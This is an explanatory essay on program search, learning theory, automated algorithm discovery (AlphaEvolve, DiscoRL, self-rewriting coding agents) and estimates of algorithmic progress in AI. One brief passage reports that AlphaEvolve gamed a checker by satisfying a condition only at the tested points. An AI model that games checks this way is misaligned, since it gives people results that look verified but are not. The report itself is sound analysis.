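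Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXItl first searches for proofs and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. By Hutter's measure, no other agent within the same limits that has such a proof can do better.

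AIXItl takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps for every action, whereas Levin search takes a similar number once per problem. With programs of 100 bits and a million steps each, the computer in the table would need 400 million years to choose each action, so making 40 moves in a chess game would take it longer than the universe has existed.

### How guided search escapes the count

A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10 billion combinations. A thief without any information may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 tries. The number of combinations is the same in both cases, but with the clicks the thief can tell when part of the combination is right.

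Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, relies on partial credit of this kind. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures its error. The program then uses calculus to work out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats with new examples.

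OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the number of possible settings has about 840 billion digits. Training updated the parameters roughly 100,000 times, so the search visited about that many settings before ending at one that could write passable English. Measuring the effect of each parameter separately would have required 175 billion extra predictions per example. Using calculus to work out all the effects together takes about twice as much computation as one prediction.

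In theory, even a tiny network can be very hard to train. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether any setting of the weights in a three-unit network fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP. But the proof relies on examples chosen to be difficult, and developers need only a good setting. A large network may have very many of them.

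Gradient descent fails when partly correct solutions score no better than random guesses. Suppose the task is to determine whether the number of 1s in 50 particular positions of a 100-bit string is even, without being told which positions matter. A learner that has identified 49 of the 50 is still right only half the time on random inputs, so it can't tell how close it is, and gradient descent gets almost no useful information. Gaussian elimination, a standard method from linear algebra, solves the problem with little more than 100 examples, so the difficulty depends on the search method.

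Changing one character of an ordinary program usually breaks it, so a failed attempt gives little indication of how close it is to a working program. Neural networks are an exception, since a small change to the parameters usually makes a small change to the behaviour. People had to discover this part of program space and the methods for searching it, and they did so by building on designs that already worked a little.

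A guided search's chance of success therefore depends mainly on whether programs slightly closer to the goal are measurably better. In text prediction they clearly are, since the error falls throughout training. For abilities beyond those of any person, developers have no human examples to train on. They can still reward a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, but it is less clear what should count as partial success in, say, founding a new science.

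### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that guided search can't reach human-like intelligence either, at least when it learns from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour and free use of any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

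In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string from a finite set B. For each situation, some smaller set of behaviours, Bₛ, counts as human-like. The engineer can draw as many pairs of situations and behaviours as she likes from a distribution D. She must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

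The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. The extra term ε(n) may be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The program therefore needs to do only slightly better than chance, and the method needs to find such a program only some of the time.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given random strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits always predicts the label correctly, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 100 and c is 0.9, the excess over one half is about 1 in 10¹⁹. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every puzzle whose solutions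 are quick to check.

Suppose that a fast learning method always met Dr. Ingenia's requirements. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set the length limit K to *k*.
2. Run the learning method several times, and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. If the best program is noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

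If a perfect program exists, the learning method will probably find one that beats chance in at least one run. If no program of that size beats chance, the method can't find one. The procedure would be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result if, as most researchers believe, NP-hard problems have no fast solution even with randomness. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it properly. They add that engineers can't avoid the result by building separate abilities and joining them, because a tractable way of doing that would also solve the whole problem tractably.

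Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of the distribution D changes during the argument. D first represents human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including ones designed to defeat a learner. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which he notes has essentially been known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the difficult cases.

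He also points out that the proof would still work if "human-like behaviour" were replaced by "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Yet neural networks learned to label those pictures in 2012. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

One possible defence is that human behaviour is varied enough to include the difficult cases. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij stress that a computer must be able to sample from D quickly, so D is not completely arbitrary. He answers that this condition still allows countless distributions that no human would ever produce. Another defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, including codes designed to be unpredictable. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random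 key. But people need pen and paper for such work, and a learner that also saw their notes might find the messages much easier to predict. Failing to guess a secret key is also weak evidence that a system is unintelligent.

Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a result about human behaviour. Existing systems also seem to conflict with the theorem, which sets a very low bar for success. A typical language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from a list of around 100,000, and its first choice matches what a person wrote far more often than one time in 100,000. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow indefinitely, so success at any particular size doesn't refute it, but it also doesn't limit what systems can do in conversations of the length people actually have.

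Van Rooij and Guest maintained their conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists, which Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* cites. They have a good case against people who call human-level AI inevitable, since nobody has a method guaranteed to produce it. Guerzhoy agrees with them on this point, and doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. But a search can succeed without a guarantee, as evolution did in producing human intelligence.

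### How much searching did evolution do?

Evolution is a guided search with very crude feedback. Each organism is a trial, and the result is roughly how many descendants it leaves. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation this search took. She used the estimate as one of several reference points for how much computation it would take to develop "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She multiplied the computation done by all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, by the time since neurons first appeared, about a billion years, to get a total of around 10⁴¹ FLOP.

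That is 200 trillion times the estimate for training Grok 4, and a computer performing 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need about 30 trillion years to match it. But blind search could do little with that much computation. At a million steps per program, Levin search could find programs of only about 116 bits, or fewer than 17 characters. The human genome has 6.2 billion bits, so partial success must have guided evolution to an enormous extent.

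Engineers might need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of natural selection was for resisting disease, finding mates and surviving the cold. Each trial also provided little information, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter. Cotra gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and her other estimates were much lower.

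However, the estimate covers only the nervous systems. A faithful rerun of evolution would also have to simulate bodies, predators and weather, a difficulty Husfeldt raises in a footnote about evolving intelligence artificially. Developers have mostly avoided this difficulty by training on text, which is easy to obtain and records what people have already learned about the world.

### A planet where the search succeeded

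The estimate also assumes that Earth's history was typical. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this assumption in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰, it still evolves somewhere in a large enough universe, and everyone who wonders how likely it was lives on a planet where it happened. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on Earth whether that was nearly certain or almost impossible.

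Our existence still proves that a path to intelligence exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how easy that path is to find. If 10⁴¹ FLOP of searching produces intelligence on only one planet in a thousand, repeating the process blindly would take about 10⁴⁴ FLOP on average. If it does so on only one planet in 10³⁰, the average would be about 10⁷¹ FLOP.

Evidence from species outside our line of descent is less affected by this problem, because observers could exist on a planet without intelligent octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. Octopuses evolved brains with a very different layout from ours, and they can learn mazes and open jars. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago, make tools even though their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. Honeybees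 have about a million neurons and can learn to tell whether two patterns are the same, even with patterns they haven't seen before.

Sophisticated learning has therefore evolved several times, which would be surprising if it required extraordinary luck. Simple learning is even more widespread. In 2023 researchers reported that box jellyfish, which have no central brain, learn to avoid obstacles after bumping into them. If animals inherited simple learning from one common ancestor, however, it evolved only once, and that may have been luck. We also can't infer from convergence how hard it was for nervous systems to appear, or for one species to develop language and science, since octopuses and crows have developed neither.

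Shulman and Bostrom also considered the timing of evolution, using a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. In this model, intelligent life requires several steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period. Earth has had life for around four billion years and may remain habitable for roughly another billion. Under the model, it is therefore unlikely that many of these steps fell within the last 600 million years, when animal brains evolved, though one or two could have.

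The strength of the selection effect also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Some philosophers hold that finding oneself alive favours theories with more observers. There would be more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so on this view our existence is evidence that it does. Others reject the principle because it also favours almost any theory that fills the universe with people. Shulman and Bostrom examined both positions and concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument from evolution still largely holds.

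Some of evolution's luck would not matter to an engineer. If the unlikely steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, an engineer with a computer can skip them. Engineers can also study the brains that evolution produced. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts took this approach in 1943, when they designed the first artificial neural networks as simplified models of nerve cells.

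## What has automated search for algorithms found?

Since 2020, several groups of researchers have used computers to search program space for better algorithms. Each search combines a space of candidate programs, a method for choosing which to try next, and a checker that scores them. These searches have found improved programs, most of them similar to ones people had already written. Nearly all the improvements came from problems where a computer can score a candidate quickly and reliably.

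### Evolving learning methods from nothing

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve complete learning methods from basic mathematics. Each program in their search space has three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. Each part is a list of instructions that use 65 possible operations, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix or taking a sine. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

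The search began with empty programs. In each cycle it took a few programs at random, copied the best one, randomly changed the copy, and deleted the oldest program. It trained each program to tell two kinds of tiny photographs apart and measured its accuracy on new photographs. The tasks were so small that one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The largest experiments ran on 10,000 cores for five days, enough for about 9 to 43 trillion tests at that rate.

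Good programs were rare even for trivial tasks. On the task of fitting a simple linear formula to data, about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-designed method, even though the researchers had allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length. Evolution was five times as efficient as random drawing on this task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder. Random drawing found no good programs when the data didn't follow a linear formula.

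Evolution did find programs that worked on these data, which the researchers had generated with small neural networks. When all the data came from one network, the evolved program stored that network's weights. With data from 100 networks, this shortcut no longer worked, and the search found a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, including the calculus for adjusting the first layer.

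The best evolved program classified 84.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same amount of computation. Experts already knew all of its techniques, which included adding noise to its inputs and summing its weights over the course of training. The search space could not express convolution, which the best image recognition systems of the time relied on, so the program was well short of the state of the art.

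### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

Later searches mostly looked for better solutions to narrower problems. One such problem is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of the computation in running a neural network. The usual method needs 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 7. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

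DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for such methods as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It learned to play by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. Simple algebra confirms without error that a finished game gives a correct method. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

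DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write variations on a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and a scoring program to keep the best. A search took millions of samples from the model, and each candidate had to be testable within 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch improved on the best known solution to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions per dimension, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, up from the 496 that mathematicians had found.

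### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch can change whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database to modify, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
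3. A Gemini language model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes an edit.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. Cheap tests come first, so that bad candidates fail early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a varied collection as well as the best programs, and the loop starts again.

A language model proposes the kinds of edits a programmer might make, instead of random changes, which usually break a program. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models than FunSearch and needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. The researchers could therefore use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single candidate. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they stopped feeding earlier finds back into the search, or when they used only a small language model.

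### A record for 4 × 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, 49, had stood for 56 years among methods that work in ordinary or complex arithmetic and, like Strassen's, can also be applied to blocks of larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly, by improving a standard program that searches for multiplication methods using gradient descent. Its fifteen edits changed how the program chose its starting values, measured its error and added random noise, among other things. The user had supplied the idea of using gradient descent, and the improved program did the final search. Versions of this program set records for 14 sizes of matrix in all.

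The practical gain is small. For matrices with 4,096 rows, applying the new method repeatedly takes about 12% fewer multiplications than applying Strassen's. Complex numbers also take longer to multiply than ordinary ones. Theorists have long known methods that are much better still, but only for impossibly large matrices.

### Savings in Google's own systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve on code that it runs constantly, where even a small improvement is worth a lot of money.

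| Code | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulator based on past workloads, then live measurements | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Verification software and the chip's designers | Removed some unnecessary bits |
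| Attention, a central step in language models | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then human experts | 32% faster |

The scheduling rule is a formula a few lines long. Automated experiments produced the faster training code in days, while engineers would have needed months. The change to the chip mattered least, because Google's other design tools had independently found the same inefficiency. None of the four results affects what Gemini learns or how much data it needs.

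### Mathematics on a larger scale

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all of them touch a central one, which is one more than the previous record. On another problem it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

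Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Most of their experiments evolved programs that search for a construction, so one slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. Many runs with a cheap language model beat the published record on one of the easier problems for only a few dollars in fees, but the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

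Advice from experts made a large difference. One problem amounts to removing as many points as possible from a q × q grid while leaving certain lines intact. On its own, AlphaEvolve removed roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it that removing about q^1.5 was possible, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found constructions of that order, and eventually matched the best known result. Being told that a better program existed, and roughly how good it was, evidently made it much easier to find.

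Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right if the score to use is obvious for some problems but not for others.

In one case, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a Gemini system called Deep Think proved that it was correct, and AlphaProof put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the corresponding construction was almost the same as one in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics", which people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They consider it the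 wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

Other groups can run similar searches without Google's AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### A learned rule for learning

The strongest candidate for a new general learning method comes from reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play a game needs an update rule, which determines how its network changes after each stretch of play. Researchers designed the standard rules by hand over decades. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-made rule with one learned from experience. Although this rule was learned only on toy tasks, programs that used it also learned to play Atari games reasonably well. Training also produced a substitute for value functions, the estimates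 of future reward on which many hand-made rules depend.

In 2025 Oh and a larger team at Google DeepMind published a much more powerful version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Its rule is a neural network. Many game-playing programs learn with the current rule, and an outer process uses gradient descent to adjust the rule so that they earn more reward. The space is every setting of the rule's parameters, and the checker is the score in the games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the resulting rule matched or beat hand-designed ones on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter test suites.

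According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the search for an earlier version of the rule took about 600 million steps of play in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total. *GREMLIN* describes a follow-up that used about 1/150 as many steps, in much simpler environments.

DiscoRL shows that an automated search can improve on the central part of a learning method, and that the rule it finds can work on more than one kind of task. But people still designed the networks, the overall form of the rule and the gradient descent that carries out its updates. The tests were also games with a single learner. When several programs learn together, each one's progress changes the situation the others face, so a rule that works for a single learner may not work for them.

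### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The program is a coding agent, a language model combined with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. A set of programming problems then tests the new version. Any version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later rounds can start from any version in it, so a mediocre agent can have much better descendants.

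After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another test, Polyglot. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without letting the improved agents do the rewriting, did worse. The gains came from features such as better editing tools and better handling of long texts. The language model, which Anthropic had trained, never changed, and neither did the procedure for choosing which agents to modify, so the program improved only the software around the model.

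Several successors relax these limits or use better search methods. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

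### AI systems that speed up AI training

In a standard Anthropic test, Claude models speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass correctness checks. *The Research Loop*, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The rise is impressive, but the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains the largest models, so there is less left to gain. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code reduced training time by 1%.

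In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic took both measurements itself, using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

Other groups have reported gains in AI training, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents that trained a small language model faster than the human record. Another team's agents found better ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. In each case the agents had a fixed score to improve.

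### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when there is no such score. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of language model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

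Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their language model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

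The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they were also co-authors of the study, whose leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do AI research. Still, a general lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the result, since the agents handled the technical work well.

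### Distance from known programs

Nearly all of these searches began near a good program. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to supply working code that only needs to perform better. The scheduling rule evolved from one already in use, and the self-modifying agents began with a working language model that had cost far more to create than the search cost to run. No published run lasted long enough to show how far a long series of such improvements could lead.

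AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and arrived at methods that people had already invented. This could be because many kinds of search would find gradient descent, or because this search may have been biased towards known methods. Real and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks and operations favoured such methods. DiscoRL's rule is the only new learning method among all the finds, and it replaces one part of an existing method.

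### What a checker has to do

A search can exploit loopholes in the checker that evaluates its solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did this, for example when a checker tested a condition only at selected points and the solution broke it between them. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* concludes that an AI system's mathematical results need either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can vouch for them.

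New learning methods are hard to check for a different reason. A method that wins in a small network may lose its advantage in a large one, and large networks take much more compute to test. If AlphaEvolve's 100 hours per candidate were hours on an H100 chip at full speed, each test would use about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than the training of GPT-2 took. A thousand such tests would use less than a thousandth of the compute estimated for training Grok 4, so a company could easily afford a search on this scale. AutoML-Zero's best program did keep its advantage on images with far more detail than those used in the search, and the 2020 update rule carried over from toy tasks to Atari, but neither test was close to the size of a modern language model.

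Even people can't reliably judge open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and concluded that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI reviewers might do better. They rejected the agents' drafts most of the time, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have recognised a good one.

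### Missing failures

Researchers report their failures inconsistently. Georgiev and colleagues describe every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. Real and colleagues state that their evolved programs beat the hand-designed network in 13 of 20 experiments. Google published four improvements to its own systems without giving the number of attempts. Developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences can likewise announce an acceptance without reporting the rejections. Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can tell from the published successes how often this kind of search succeeds.

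## Have better algorithms arrived in sudden jumps?

Automated searches have so far produced mostly modest improvements to known programs. People have been searching for much longer and have found a few algorithms, such as Karatsuba's method of multiplication, that were far better than anything before them. In AI, the most important inventions of the past decade seem to have been worth only a few years of ordinary progress when they appeared, though the transformer probably became much more useful as developers used more compute.

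### Measuring a jump in years

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The discontinuity's size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. The rating of the best chess program, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

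Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At that rate, the rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts leaves out the first appearance of anything new, because any rise from zero is infinitely large compared with earlier progress. Otherwise, even the first scooter of a new brand would count as a sudden jump.

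### Large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It classed jumps worth 10 to 100 years of progress as moderate and those worth more than 100 years as large.

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 large ones. Many of these were in trends too irregular to extend with confidence. Only 14 of the large jumps clearly departed from an established trend, and those 14 came from just ten events. The table gives examples of large jumps.

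| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |

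AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a rough upper limit on how common jumps are elsewhere. Even so, 26 of the 38 trends had no clear large jump. On average, large jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Large jumps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind contained 32 of the 39 large jumps, while the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained none. This may be because engineers can often push one feature to an extreme by spending more or giving up something else. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they released more per dollar.

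An invention can also change the pace of later progress. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The printing press cut the doubling time of European book production from 104 years to 43.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image recognition competition, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's win persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, but the competition had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

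### Algorithms outside AI

In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites the survey's finding that between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware for problems with a million items.

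Progress on a single problem tends to come in steps, because each better method is a separate invention. The size of the step depends on the size of the input. Karatsuba's method multiplies n-digit numbers faster than the school method by a factor of roughly n^0.42. Ignoring overheads, that factor is less than 3 for ten-digit numbers and about 300 for million-digit numbers.

Software that combines many methods has improved more smoothly, though its pace varies. Programs for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, but better algorithms made them only about 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020. For programs that check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Programs from 2019 running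 on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers.

### How researchers estimate progress in AI

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The most direct way to measure it is to train models with old and new methods to the same level and compare the compute used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute with 2019 methods than with 2012 methods.

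Nobody can repeat every historical training run, so most researchers estimate the trend from published results. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers represented algorithmic progress by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, which treats better methods as equivalent to more parameters and more data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two growth rates together give the yearly reduction in the compute needed.

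They found that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This amounts to a fall by a factor of roughly 3 a year. If compute requirements fall by a factor of f each year, the halving time in months is

12 × log 2 / log f.

For f = 3, this gives 12 × 0.301 / 0.477, or 7.6 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, placing 179 models on a single scale of ability based on 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It estimated the effect of compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying the compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's ability by 0.168 points. Among the best models, ability rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what compute could explain. A year of better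 methods therefore raised ability as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, studied only models from 2023 to 2025 for *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose several levels of performance and tracked how the smallest amount of compute that had so far reached each one fell over time. The median fall was 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60×.

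| Study | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability across 38 tests | about 6× (range 1–50×) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2 to 2.9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other two studies also count some of the gains from later stages of training, which developers have improved a great deal since 2023.

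MIRI's figure is also higher because it is easier to catch up with a leading model than to build one. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities while using 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore lets developers match an existing model with much less compute, but it doesn't explain how anyone built the first model of that ability.

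Small samples can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 240 million, in a year. The 2025 study's range of 1 to 50× also reflects a small sample. Two of the three Llama generations suggest 4× or 5× a year, and the third suggests 20×.

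All three studies rely on test results, so they overstate progress if developers have trained their models to do well on tests. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, also acknowledges that he wrongly treated all companies as having equally good methods at any given time. In the Epoch AI article, he guesses 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. MIRI's researcher expects 20× over the next year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

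None of these figures shows whether progress comes in jumps, because each study fits a steady trend to its data. One large advance midway through the period could produce much the same average as many small ones.

### What the transformer contributed

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. A transformer can use any earlier token directly, so it doesn't have to fit a long passage into a summary.

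Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. At the average rate of progress they estimated, that is nearly two years' worth. Even the top of the range comes to less than four years, so the transformer would fall well short of a moderate discontinuity.

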